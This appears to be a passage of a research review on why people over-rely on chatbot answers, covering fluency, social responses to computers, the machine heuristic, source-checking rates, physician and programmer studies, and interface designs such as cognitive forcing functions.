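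A model with a lower hallucination rate does not necessarily get a larger share of its answers right. Claude Fable 5.2 at maximum effort answered 79% of the questions correctly and had a net score of 67 (the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones), so it answered about 12% wrongly. Its hallucination rate, which is wrong answers as a share of all questions not answered correctly, was roughly 57% (12 ÷ 21). A hypothetical model that answered only 40% correctly but had a hallucination rate of 20% would also answer 12% wrongly (0.2 × 60%). But about 23% of its answers would be wrong (12 ÷ 52), compared with 13% for Claude Fable 5.2 (12 ÷ 91), ignoring any partial answers.

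The hallucination rate doesn't measure how confident a wrong answer sounds. Two models with the same rate could therefore mislead people to different degrees if one hedged its guesses and the other stated them plainly.

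## Why would presentation alone change what people accept?

Hedges understandably affect reliance, since they can help readers judge whether an answer is right. Putting the same words in a chat window gives readers no new information, but researchers have proposed several reasons why it might still affect reliance, most of them older than today's chatbots. These explanations differ on whether people would follow a chatbot or a plain display more readily, and on whether conversation makes people believe everything more or only makes them miss errors.

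### Ease of reading

One proposal is that people treat processing fluency, the ease with which they take in information, as a sign of truth. In *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, Reber and Schwarz (1999) asked 229 undergraduates whether 32 statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" were true. Some statements appeared in blue or red, which were easy to read on the white screen, and others in green, yellow or light blue, which were harder to read. The students judged the easily read statements true more often than chance, and the others about as often as chance.

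The effect was small, about 0.13 standard deviations. In later experiments, clear print made a statement seem truer only if the statements before it had been harder or easier to read. Anderl and colleagues' participants saw every passage in the same format, so they had no such contrast to notice.

Ease of seeing a sentence affects how true it seems less than ease of grasping its content does. *Truth is in the mind, but beauty is in the eye* (Vogel, Silva and colleagues, 2020) tested the two separately. Participants first saw paraphrases of half the trivia statements, then rated the truth of all the statements, shown in high or low contrast, on a six-point scale. Familiar content raised the ratings by 0.43 points in one experiment and 0.82 in another, while high contrast raised them by 0.10 and 0.24.

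A chat window changes how a text looks but not its content, so any effect through fluency should be slight. Fluency might have a larger effect when a chatbot writes its own answers in simpler language, although Huschens and colleagues found that people considered ChatGPT's texts clearer than Wikipedia's but no more trustworthy.

The same-text experiments fit the fluency account poorly. Anderl and colleagues found that people took in the typed chat about as easily as the static page, and the voice less easily, yet rated the voice as more credible than the page. The difficulty may have lowered the voice's ratings somewhat, but if so, something else must have raised them by more.

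Fluency should also make both true and false statements more credible, but in Zalass-Knyziak and Cantarero's experiment, only the false health claims were more credible in the ChatGPT format. The true claims averaged 3.17 out of 5 in the article, so they could have been rated higher.

### Treating a computer as a speaker

*Machines and Mindlessness* (Nass and Moon, 2000) reviews experiments in which people applied social rules to computers. People stereotyped computers by gender, were polite to them and returned their favours. In one politeness experiment, people rated a computer's performance more favourably when that computer asked for the rating than when a different one did. People also thought a television set labelled as a specialist showed better programmes than one labelled as a generalist.

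Nass and Moon call these responses mindless, meaning that a cue sets off a social habit without much thought, and they reject the explanation that people believe the computer is human. Their account would explain why Chen and colleagues found that a video presenting language models as companions changed what people believed about the models but not how often they accepted answers. If the habits depend on cues in the interface, a video about the nature of language models should have little effect on acceptance. The result would be the same if social habits had no influence on reliance.

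Politeness gives people a reason to praise a computer, but not a reason to believe it. The philosopher Paul Grice's theory of conversation helps explain the belief. He argued that people understand each other by assuming that speakers cooperate, which includes following the maxim of quality, to say only what they believe to be true and have evidence for. Anderl and colleagues suggest that people extend this assumption to conversational agents. Readers presumably expect an encyclopedia to be truthful too, so this explains the effect of presentation only if a visible speaker strengthens that expectation.

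Grice also held that cooperative speakers give as much information as the listener needs. If a restaurant announces that inspectors saw no rats in the kitchen on three days last week, people infer that there were rats on the other days. Listeners who assume a speaker is cooperative will therefore accept what the speaker says but wonder about any omissions.

This would explain why people reacted badly to a missing restaurant grade in a conversation. In a later experiment in *Conversational technology and reactions to withheld information*, which controlled the content more tightly, 801 people said whether they would hire a dog walker. About half learned that he had not enabled customer references, and the rest saw or heard a reference from a customer. Among those who got no reference, people who listened to a recorded conversation with Google's voice assistant were less willing to hire him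 than people who read the same statement on a screen, and more of them remembered that references were missing. An experiment on restaurants found a similar reaction using screenshots of a typed chat.

These people had reason to suspect the dog walker or the restaurant owner, but no particular reason to suspect the assistant. So the results are compatible with people being more likely to believe what a chatbot says. A false answer that sounds complete has no visible gap to make people suspicious.

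Giving speakers extra credibility still doesn't explain why the true health claims didn't become more credible. Truth-default theory, which Zalass-Knyziak and Cantarero discuss, fits better. Under this theory, people believe a message unless something in it triggers suspicion. If conversation makes people overlook these triggers, it will make claims that contain them more credible without changing the credibility of sound claims. Geipel and Keysar's listeners showed the same pattern, missing more false premises than readers did but answering ordinary questions about equally well. However, no experiment on chat formats has measured whether people notice fewer triggers, and Anderl and colleagues' participants reported similar mental effort in every format.

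### Trusting a machine because it is a machine

The machine heuristic would have the opposite effect. This is a mental shortcut, proposed by the media researcher S. Shyam Sundar, in which people assume a computer's output is objective and free of human bias, emotion and hidden motives. If people use this shortcut, they would accept a system's output less readily as the system becomes more like a person. They would follow a bare number more readily than a chatty assistant, and a chatbot more readily than a human.

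Amiot, Charoy and Dinet (2023), in *Whom Do We Trust?*, compared how 48 people responded to a chatbot and a human. Each person answered 20 multiple-choice questions about surviving in the wilderness, such as how to tell which plants are safe to eat. Half the participants were told they were talking to a chatbot called "COCCO", and half to a human researcher called "Hugo". An experimenter sent the messages in both cases, following the same script. On about half of the questions, the assistant contradicted the person's answer and let them change it, sometimes adding a hint.

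| Help with the contradiction | Changed their answer, COCCO | Changed their answer, Hugo |
|---|---|---|
| No hint | 50% of 86 | 13% of 94 |
| Hint given automatically | 73% of 106 | 47% of 100 |
| Hint requested | 83% of 12 | 50% of 6 |
| All contradictions | 64% of 204 | 31% of 200 |

The assistant contradicted right and wrong answers alike, so a contradiction without a hint carried no information. If a person's first answer to a three-option question is right with probability *p*, switching to one of the other two options at random makes them right with probability (1 − *p*)/2, which is lower than *p* whenever *p* is above one third. Anyone who could do better than guessing should have ignored these contradictions, but people gave in to those from COCCO half the time. Amiot and colleagues do not report how many changes replaced a right answer with a wrong one, so the figures measure compliance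 and only suggest over-reliance.

The machine heuristic is one explanation for the gap, but COCCO and Hugo differed in more than their labels. COCCO replied in about two seconds and used a few stock phrases, while Hugo took about twelve, varied his wording and made typing errors. People also argued more with Hugo, sending him 75 messages justifying an answer, compared with four to COCCO. They may have kept their answers because they had just defended them.

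The COCCO group may also have assumed that the researchers wanted them to follow the chatbot. Amiot and colleagues reject this because the people who followed COCCO most thought they had scored worse. That doesn't rule it out, since people who followed bad advice to please the researchers would also think they had scored worse. With only 24 people in each group, a few unusually stubborn or compliant ones could also have changed the totals substantially.

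Zalass-Knyziak and Cantarero found the reverse. People rated false health claims as more credible in a human's forum post than in a ChatGPT conversation (2.83 against 2.56 out of 5, p = 0.032). The forum username hinted at medical expertise, while Hugo's profile showed only that he was a researcher on the team. People reading about urine therapy also hadn't committed to an answer, so they could agree with the post without backing down.

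Both assistants in Amiot and colleagues' experiment used chat, so it did not test whether people follow a plain display more than a chatbot. Other results give little support to the prediction that they do. Pak and colleagues' participants relied more on a health app when it showed a doctor's photograph than when it showed gears. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, a video presenting language models as machines did not raise people's agreement with the models' answers, and it made people warier of answers that contradicted themselves.

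### Feeling that one understands

In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zips and flush toilets. They then asked them to explain step by step how each device worked and to rate their understanding again. The ratings fell because people discovered gaps in their knowledge when they tried to explain. Rozenblit and Keil called the earlier overestimate the illusion of explanatory depth.

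The people in their study had this illusion before anyone explained a device to them, so applying it to AI explanations goes beyond the original finding. A loan officer who reads that a short credit history lowered an applicant's score may feel that they understand the model until they try to predict its decision on the next applicant.

If that happens, explanations should increase acceptance with or without a dialogue. The results of He and colleagues fit this, since people accepted more wrong loan recommendations with the explanation dashboard than with no explanation. The illusion is a weaker explanation for any further effect of chat, because people who used the scripted chats did not report significantly better understanding than dashboard users. It is weaker still for the passages about wolves or the Titanic, where there was no model to understand.

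Croom (2025), in *Interactivity and Illusions of Ability*, proposes that people make a different mistake and credit themselves with what a tool can do. Typing a question and watching a tailored reply appear gives people a sense of control, which may blur the line between their own ability and the tool's.

Croom gave 264 accounting students the earnings reports of two invented companies, with five questions about each. One group could ask a chatbot called FinGPT questions, and it typed out its replies. A second group saw the same questions and nearly identical answers as static text, and a third group did not have FinGPT. The students then rated how well they could answer such questions about another company without help, and took a ten-question quiz on the two reports.

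| | Interactive FinGPT | Static FinGPT | No FinGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating of own ability (1 to 11) | 6.69 | 6.22 | 6.11 |
| Quiz score (out of 10) | 6.05 | 6.65 | 4.62 |

Students who used the interactive version rated their own ability higher than those who read the static text, but remembered less on the quiz. The evidence for the quiz difference is stronger (p = 0.014). For the ratings, Croom used a one-tailed test, which detects only a difference in the predicted direction, and got p = 0.036. The more usual two-tailed test would give about 0.07.

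The groups may also not have been fully comparable. Croom excluded 18 students who did not use FinGPT, and most of them probably came from the interactive group, where students had to type a question to use it. Judging from the test statistics, this group ended up with 76 students and the static group with 103. If students who ignore a chatbot tend to rate themselves differently from those who use it, excluding the non-users would have changed the interactive group's average.

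In a second experiment, 120 students could all type questions to FinGPT, but one version was slower and less conversational. In a third, 389 people with investing experience evaluated one company. Self-ratings were higher with the more interactive version, by 0.53 points in the second experiment and by 0.45 in the third when the questions were complex. The two-tailed p-values would be about 0.10 and 0.20. All three experiments gave estimates close to half a point, so a small effect is plausible, though no single experiment establishes it. With simple questions, the interactive group rated themselves about half a point lower, but that difference could easily be chance.

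Croom also expected interactivity to make people more willing to invest, especially after complex questions, but the estimated increase was about the same for simple and complex questions (p = 0.991 for the difference). A further analysis linked interactivity to willingness to invest through people's confidence in their ability to evaluate the company, but only for complex questions. Participants rated that ability after stating their willingness to invest, so their answer about investing may have influenced the rating.

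Inflated self-assessment could increase or decrease reliance, because a person who overrates their own ability might check a chatbot's answer less carefully or might dismiss it in favour of their own. In the first experiment, students with the interactive version wrote answers that resembled FinGPT's output more closely than the static group's answers did (0.615 against 0.549 on a measure of textual similarity, p = 0.020). This suggests that they relied on it more, but Croom did not plant errors in FinGPT's answers, so the experiment can't show whether they would have copied mistakes.

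Amiot and colleagues' participants do not seem to have mistaken COCCO's ability for their own. The more often they changed their answers, the worse they thought they had done (a correlation of −0.56). FinGPT's users may have felt more in control, though, because it answered questions they had chosen to ask, whereas COCCO contradicted its users.

### Losing the overview

Conversation may also make errors harder to catch by spreading facts over several replies. On the cost-benefit account of checking, people are more tempted to accept an answer when checking it means remembering earlier replies or scrolling back. Errors should be harder to catch when a person has more facts to compare, and hardest when the contradiction is between replies that are far apart.

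The factory experiment fits this pattern. The chatbot's lead over the dashboard disappeared on the hardest task, as Figliè and colleagues' extension of cognitive fit theory would predict. Croom's quiz results may fit too, because students with the static text could see all five answers at once. Croom prefers the explanation that students with the interactive version concentrated on getting information from FinGPT and paid less attention to the information itself. Those students also had to type within the same five-minute limit. The gap in quiz scores remained after Croom adjusted for how many questions each student had answered, but the adjustment may not account for everything that hurried students missed.

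Loss of overview cannot explain why people found false health claims more credible in a ChatGPT screenshot, since they could see the whole text at once. It also may not explain any difference in the loan experiment, because the dashboard kept each kind of explanation under a separate tab, so its users could not see everything at once either.

### Experiments that would separate the explanations

Most comparisons of a chatbot with a page change several of these influences at once. Researchers could keep the words the same and vary one influence at a time. Sundar and Nass (2000), in *Source orientation in human-computer interaction*, provide a model for one such test. They gave everyone an identical interaction but told some people they were dealing with a computer and others that they were dealing with its programmer.

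| Change | Explanation tested | Expected result if the explanation is right |
|---|---|---|
| Make some passages harder to read, in both the chat and the page | Fluency | Those passages lose credibility in both formats, whether true or false |
| Show a question and answer as a dialogue or as a heading and paragraph | Social response | People miss more errors in the dialogue |
| Say that the same replies come from a person, a chatbot or a database | Machine heuristic | People accept most from the database and least from the person |
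| Ask people to explain the model's verdict before they decide | Illusion of explanatory depth | They feel less sure that they understand, and accept fewer wrong verdicts |
| Let one person ask questions while another watches the same exchange | Inflated self-assessment | The person asking rates their own ability higher |
| Collect all the replies on one page before the decision | Loss of overview | People catch more contradictions between replies |

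Some of these changes would affect more than one influence. Asking someone to explain a verdict also slows them down, so another group should spend the same time on a task that involves no explaining. A person who asks the questions may care more about the answers than someone who watches, so the researchers could assign both people the same questions and pay both for correct decisions.

The experiments would also need to include right and wrong answers in every version and count how often people accept each. If dialogue raised acceptance of both equally, that would support the idea that people generally presume speakers tell the truth. If it raised acceptance only of wrong answers, the better explanation would be that people miss cues that would normally make them doubt an answer. Comparing errors contained in a single reply with inconsistencies between two distant replies would show how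 much of the problem comes from not seeing the whole output at once.

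## Do people check a chatbot's answers, and does experience protect them?

In everyday use, people can choose whether to ask a chatbot before deciding, and can look elsewhere if they doubt its answer. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) sorts earlier research by whether it measured scepticism, verification or reliance. The distinction matters because people may never doubt a wrong answer, doubt it but not check it, or check it and accept it anyway.

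Most experiments on checking compare a chatbot with no help, or right advice with wrong advice. Few compare a chatbot with the same advice on a plain display. These experiments as a whole are good evidence that people over-rely on chatbots, but most cannot show that conversation is the cause.

### Puzzles with an optional chatbot

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave people seven short puzzles that each had a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

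The first experiment had 359 participants in a laboratory. Of these, 121 worked alone, while 238 had ChatGPT (running GPT-4o) beside each puzzle and could use or ignore it. Hidden instructions made the chatbot randomly give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short explanation.

| | Chatbot right | Chatbot wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Opened the chatbot | 54.4% | 52.8% |
| Followed it, once opened | 92.7% | 79.8% |
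| Solved the puzzle (opened or not) | 71.0% | 31.5% |

People working alone solved 45.8% of the puzzles.

The 80% rate of following wrong answers overstates the chatbot's influence, because people already found those answers tempting. Those working alone got 54% of the puzzles wrong, and many presumably gave the same wrong answers as the chatbot. The fall in accuracy is a better measure, at about 14 percentage points across all puzzles, including those for which people never opened the chatbot. If the chatbot had no influence on the puzzles for which people didn't open it, accuracy fell by about 27 points on the others (14.3 ÷ 0.528).

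Having the chatbot also made people more confident. They rated their confidence at 77% on average, compared with 65% for people working alone, even though about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong.

Shaw and Nave call this pattern cognitive surrender, which they define as "the behavioral and motivational tendency to defer judgment, effort, and responsibility" to an AI's output, especially when it is fluent, confident or easy to get. They distinguish it from cognitive offloading, in which a person hands over part of a task but keeps thinking, as when using a calculator. They also consider it broader than automation bias, because the person stops deliberating altogether.

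Their data show what people answered but not whether they had stopped thinking. The researchers pooled their experiments and looked at cases where someone had opened the chatbot and it was wrong. In 73% of these cases, people followed the wrong answer, which the researchers counted as surrender. In 20%, people rejected it and gave the right answer, which they counted as offloading. In the remaining 7%, people rejected it but gave another wrong answer. Someone who worked hard on a puzzle, reached the tempting wrong answer and then saw the chatbot give the same one would also be counted as surrendering, so the 73% is better read as a rate of over-reliance.

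Haste does not seem to explain why people follow wrong answers. In a second experiment, with 485 people, those with 30 seconds per puzzle followed 72% of the wrong answers they saw, and those with unlimited time followed 75%.

Money and feedback made more difference. In a third experiment, with 450 people, some earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer and learned immediately whether they had been correct. They rejected 42% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20% in the control group, and followed slightly more of its right ones (92% against 88%). They got better at telling right answers from wrong ones, rather than more suspicious of the chatbot in general, but they still accepted more than half of the wrong answers. Because they received both money and feedback, the effects of the two can't be separated.

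### Programmers who looked for errors

People can also check an answer and still miss its errors. Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues (2023), in *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, asked 12 programmers to compare ChatGPT's answers with human answers from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. They had to rate how correct each answer was, so they had a reason to look for mistakes. All of them tested code from at least one answer, and seven searched Google for terms they did not know. They still failed to recognise 39% of the incorrect ChatGPT answers.

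The researchers also examined ChatGPT's answers to 517 programming questions and found incorrect information in 52% of them. That figure is out of date because it describes the free version of ChatGPT in 2023, which ran GPT-3.5. The 39% may not apply to newer models either, because they make different mistakes, which could be easier or harder to find.

The programmers preferred the human answer 65% of the time and ChatGPT's 35% of the time. Of the ChatGPT answers they preferred, 77% contained errors. They liked how thorough, well structured and polite the answers were, and one said of ChatGPT, "It feels like it's trying to teach me something". When the researchers asked why they had missed errors, seven programmers mentioned logical-sounding explanations and thorough, readable solutions, and six mentioned their own lack of expertise.

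People don't always know what influenced them, so these reasons are only suggestive. The study also doesn't isolate the effect of ChatGPT's style, because the human answers had different content and came from a forum, which is a kind of conversation. The comparison does show that people could dislike most of a chatbot's answers and still overlook many of its mistakes.

### How often people open the sources

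Links to web pages should make a chatbot's answers easier to check, but chatbots often provide none. Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Links Out Most On Travel Questions* reports an estimate by the analytics company Similarweb that ChatGPT cited a source in only 6.8% of its answers to US desktop users in May 2026. The share was 22.6% for travel questions but 4.8% for education, where a student may have few other ways to spot a mistake.

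When links appear, people rarely click them. MarTech's *Almost no one is clicking on ChatGPT links* describes a leaked OpenAI file with figures for one of the most successful pages. ChatGPT displayed links to that page 610,775 times, and users clicked them 4,238 times, or 0.69%. For most other pages, the rate was 0.1% or lower.

Surveys give a higher figure. In a nationally representative UK study that Ipsos conducted for a publishers' trade body, one in four ChatGPT users said they click through to links (Reeves, 2026, *Unreliable AI answers are ‘good enough’ for most users of platforms*). This is compatible with the earlier figure because the survey counts people, while the earlier figure counts displays of a link, and someone who opens one link in a hundred could truthfully say that they click through.

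Neither figure measures checking directly, because a person may click a link to buy something, or check an answer by searching for it separately. In Yazan and colleagues' quiz on questions with conflicting sources, people opened an outside page for more than 60% of the questions. But they earned money for right answers, knew they were in a study and had a search button on screen. Everyday users probably check much less, though no study has measured both groups in the same way. The click figures also lack a baseline, such as how often people follow the references on a static page with the same text.

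Reading the sources may not be enough either. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 physicians working in dermatology to answer 16 multiple-choice questions each. After giving a first answer, the physicians saw the choice of an AI system called CORA, along with passages it cited from guidelines and a textbook. They had to judge whether each passage supported CORA's answer before they could keep or change their own.

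The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They switched from wrong answers to CORA's right ones 64.3% of the time (RAIR) and kept right answers against its wrong ones 64.6% of the time (RSR). These rates add up to about 129%, well above the 100% expected if the physicians had switched equally often whether CORA was right or wrong.

But whether the physicians resisted CORA's wrong answers depended on how they read the citations. When they had first been right and CORA was wrong, they kept their answer in 23 of 25 cases (92%) if they thought no passage supported CORA, but in only 8 of 23 (35%) if they thought at least one did. Chanda and colleagues suggest that a passage about the right disease or drug can seem to support an answer without establishing it.

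These percentages are imprecise because there were only 48 cases in all. The physicians also rated the passages after seeing CORA's answer, so those it had already persuaded may have been more inclined to find support for it. Chanda and colleagues did not vary the citations or include a group without them, so the experiment cannot show that citations caused the mistakes. It does show that physicians can read the evidence and still give up a right answer. This happened without any dialogue, as CORA supplied only its chosen option and the passages.

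### Wrong advice for doctors

In a randomised trial in Pakistan in 2025, researchers deliberately inserted errors into ChatGPT's advice, whereas CORA's mistakes arose naturally. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports the results for 44 physicians, who each diagnosed six written cases. Half of them could consult GPT-4o's ordinary recommendations. For the other half, three of the six recommendations contained errors. Both groups could use conventional medical resources and were free to ignore the chatbot. About 70% consulted it, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

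Physicians given error-free recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those given flawed ones. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Physicians' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with error-free advice and 76.1% with flawed advice.

These averages cover all six cases, but only three included errors in the chatbot's advice. If the other three recommendations helped both groups equally, the overall loss of 14 points implies a loss of about 28 points on the cases with errors. The control group had correct advice on those same cases, so part of the loss comes from missing that help rather than from being misled. A third group with no chatbot would have separated these two effects.

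Doctors were vulnerable to wrong advice long before chatbots. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI system. Each suggestion was just a category on the standard scale for reporting mammograms. The first ten were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

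| Radiologists | Correct ratings, suggestion right | Correct ratings, suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

So a bare category misled even very experienced readers. The drop looks larger than in the Pakistani trial, but the tasks and scoring differ too much for a fair comparison. In particular, the radiologists could not avoid seeing the suggestion, while the physicians in Pakistan chose whether to consult ChatGPT.

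*Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) cites an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which people wrote all of the advice, but some of it was labeled as AI advice. Inaccurate advice lowered participants' accuracy whichever label it had.

### Does knowing the subject help?

Expertise in the subject is the kind of experience that most clearly protects people. Very experienced radiologists rejected wrong suggestions much more often than beginners did, but they still misread more than half of the mammograms that came with a wrong suggestion.

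Orson Xu and colleagues found a similar difference in a larger study of skin diagnosis, published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026 and described in Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*. Nearly 800 people, from members of the public to primary care physicians, used an AI tool that explained its diagnoses in ordinary language. Explanations written by a language model raised laypeople's accuracy the most when the AI was right (about 13%) and lowered it the most when the AI was wrong (about 21%). Physicians' accuracy held steady when the AI was wrong. Medical students, who had practised little, deferred to wrong advice more than the physicians did.

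Xu argues that experts can test an AI's explanation against what they already know, whereas for novices it becomes part of the evidence. This fits the results, and it suggests that expertise should protect people less when they have not yet formed a view, because they have less to test the explanation against. Physicians did defer more to the AI when they saw its answer before making their own judgement, particularly when the answer came with a language model's explanation.

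Other results show the limits of expertise. The dermatology physicians gave up right answers when they thought CORA's citations supported a wrong one, and prose explanations misled clinicians reading X-rays in Kayser and colleagues' experiment. Kabir and colleagues found no significant link between programmers' knowledge of a topic and how many errors they missed, but with 12 participants they could easily have overlooked one. Nearly all the medical studies used written cases or single images. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* says the same of most randomised research on language models and physicians. A doctor who can examine a patient has more ways to notice that advice is wrong, but may have less time.

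### AI literacy and data literacy

Every physician in the Pakistani trial had completed a 20-hour AI literacy course on language models, which included how to evaluate their output critically. They were still susceptible to wrong advice. The trial had no untrained group, so it cannot show whether, or by how much, the training reduced their errors.

The evidence on AI literacy is mixed. In Yazan and colleagues' two experiments, people with higher literacy scores gave more right answers when a chatbot was wrong, but were also more likely to follow an assistant's advice on a flood budget. Knowing that chatbots can invent facts may prompt someone to check an answer, but they still need some way to tell which facts are invented. Expertise in the subject helps with that.

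Data literacy, the ability to find and interpret figures, matters most when the alternative to a chatbot is a dashboard. In Figliè and colleagues' experiment, industrial managers who rated their own data literacy as low seemed to gain most from the chatbot. They may also be the least able to notice when a chatbot has combined figures incorrectly, but the experiment did not test that.

### Practice without feedback

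Frequent use of chatbots might teach people when to distrust them. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested how quickly people learn this from repeated conversations. University students first answered 30 difficult two-option questions, mostly about physics and probability. They then discussed five of the questions with GPT-4.5, which was instructed to argue for a particular answer as persuasively as possible.

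In the first four conversations, the model argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the student. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the student, on a question the student had felt unsure about. In the first experiment, 123 students saw the correct answer after each conversation. In the fifth conversation, the model persuaded 95% of students if it had always been right before, 80% if right half the time, and 61% if always wrong.

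Students learned from the model's record, but four mistakes in a row did not stop most of them from following it again. Following it was not necessarily an error, because the model was right in the fifth conversation for about half of the students, whatever its record. But students were no more likely to follow it when it was right. It persuaded them 76% of the time when arguing for the right answer and 82% when arguing for the wrong one, a difference that could easily be chance.

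Without feedback, the model's record made no reliable difference. Jones and colleagues report that people adopted the answer of a consistently wrong model 48% of the time and that of a consistently right model 38% of the time. With feedback, the figures were 21% and 67%. (These rates are lower than in the first experiment, probably because later experiments ended with a question about which people felt confident.)

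People who never find out whether a chatbot's answers were right may grow comfortable with it through long experience without getting better at judging it. Daily ChatGPT users in Yazan and colleagues' survey were more willing than others to accept some errors, but that may be why they became daily users. Five conversations in one session are also a poor model of years of use, during which people occasionally discover mistakes, as programmers do whenever code fails to run.

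### A conversation against a one-line hint

Jones and colleagues also compared a live conversation with plain advice, which few studies have done. In their third experiment, some people discussed the question with the model, while others saw only a line stating the AI assistant's answer. The conversation was substantially more persuasive.

This is evidence that talking to a language model can increase reliance more than its recommendation alone. It is weaker evidence about the effect of presentation, because the conversation also included arguments that weren't in the hint. The model could adapt those arguments to each person's objections, and its replies were meant to persuade, which an ordinary chatbot's usually aren't.

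The conversation may also have given people arguments to judge. When people were very confident in their first answer, the model was more persuasive arguing for the truth than for a falsehood. The researchers found no such advantage for the one-line hints, which look the same whether they are right or wrong. A future study could have a third group read another person's conversation as a static page of arguments. If the live conversation persuaded more people than the page did, especially of wrong answers, the interaction would be a more likely cause than the arguments.

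## Which interface changes reduce over-reliance, and what do they cost?

Many people accept a chatbot's answers without checking them, so designers have tried to make errors easier to see or to make people think before accepting an answer. Hiding the machine's advice would end over-reliance, but people would also lose the correct advice. A useful change must lead people to reject more wrong outputs while still accepting correct ones, and they must be willing to tolerate any extra time or loss of satisfaction.

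### Making people think before they accept

A cognitive forcing function is a design feature that interrupts a quick decision and pushes the person to think. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three of them with 199 people. Participants looked at photographs of meals, picked out the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and chose a replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI suggested both and was right on nine of every twelve questions. When it was wrong, it overlooked the main source of carbohydrates and picked an ingredient with few.

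One forcing design made people decide before they saw the suggestion, then let them change their minds. Another showed the suggestion only if they clicked a button, and a third made them wait 30 seconds for it. The comparison designs showed the suggestion and an explanation immediately.

| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
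| Found it when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Accepted the AI's wrong ingredient | n/a | 64% | 48% |
| "The system was complex" (1 to 5) | 3.19 | 2.64 | 2.95 |

Forcing reduced over-reliance, but people still did much worse on these questions than people with no AI. Overall accuracy barely moved, which suggests that the forcing designs lost something when the AI was right. Buçinca and colleagues don't report that figure, but it follows from the others. With nine right suggestions and three wrong ones, people found the right ingredient in about 72% of the cases where the AI was right when they saw its suggestion at once, and in about 67% with forcing. The 5-point loss could be chance. If it is real, the value of forcing depends on how often the machine errs:

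**Change in accuracy** = share of outputs that are wrong × gain on those − share that are right × loss on those

In this experiment, that comes to an accuracy gain of 0.25 × 19 − 0.75 × 5 = 1 percentage point. If people responded the same way to an AI that was right 90% of the time, accuracy would fall by 2.6 points (0.1 × 19 − 0.9 × 5). Forcing could still be worthwhile there if accepting a wrong output does much more harm than rejecting a right one, as it may in medicine.

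The three forcing designs did not differ significantly from one another, so the experiment doesn't show that deciding first is the best of them. Deciding first also isn't enough to prevent over-reliance. Everyone in He and colleagues' loan experiment decided before seeing the model's recommendation, and dashboard users still accepted 85% of its wrong recommendations. Experiments that ask for a first answer may underestimate everyday over-reliance, because asking for one is itself a forcing design.

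The forcing designs reduced satisfaction less than Buçinca and colleagues imply in their abstract, where they write that people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most. People rated the forcing designs as more complex, but their trust in the AI and their wish to use the system again were not significantly lower.

But the benefit may be uneven. Among people who enjoy hard thinking, forcing raised the share of fully correct replacements from 2% to 11% when the AI was wrong. Among the others, the share rose from 3% to 6%, which was not statistically significant. Both groups improved about equally at the easier step of finding the right ingredient.

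### Flagging the moment without naming the move

An interface can also withhold its recommendation and only point out that a decision matters. Poulidis, Ge and colleagues describe a test of this in INSEAD Knowledge's *Should AI Nudge You or Tell You What to Do?* About 300 chess players from 55 countries, 36 of them with master titles, played full games. In some games, a chess engine showed them the best move at critical moments. In others, it flagged such moments without naming a move, and in the rest it gave no help.

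Players did better when they saw the best move or a flag than when they had no help. Seeing the best move improved the immediate move more than a flag did, but afterwards players made more mistakes and took longer to decide. The moves that followed a flag were stronger. Strong players got more than 70% of the benefit of seeing the best move from a flag alone, while weaker players often needed to be told what to play. The article gives no other effect sizes, so the size of the later decline is unclear.

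The engine's advice was highly accurate, so this was a drawback of relying on good advice, not over-reliance in the sense of accepting wrong output. Poulidis and colleagues think players who were given a move put in less effort and so were less prepared for the next one. One player told them, "I got lazy and just trusted the (action) signals without calculating."

Narayanan, Panjwani and colleagues (2026) point to another possible cause in *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions*. The best move is best only if the player can follow it up correctly. A strong engine's recommendation may lead an amateur into a position that only a master knows how to play, where the amateur will struggle however hard they think. If that is the main cause, the remedy is to recommend moves the player can follow up, and there is no need to withhold the move.

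The finding applies best to decisions that build on one another, such as treating a patient over several days. It applies less well to a loan officer assessing unrelated applicants, because the decision about one applicant doesn't affect the next.

### Marking doubtful facts

A chatbot can also mark the parts of an answer that are most likely to be wrong. In *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice*, Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2023) first measured the problem by asking 90 people to pick the car with more cargo space for its length from each pair they were shown. Some used a search engine that returned links, and others used a tool built on GPT-3.5 that answered in sentences.

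On four routine pairs, both groups chose correctly more than 90% of the time. The researchers had picked the fifth pair because the language model tended to get it wrong, giving one car's cargo space with the rear seats up instead of folded down. On that pair, 47% of people using the model chose correctly, compared with 93% of people using the search engine. Nobody who received the wrong figure asked about it again. The two groups rated their tools as equally reliable. The search engine's links led to different and mostly correct content, so the gap reflects the model's error as well as how it presented the answer.

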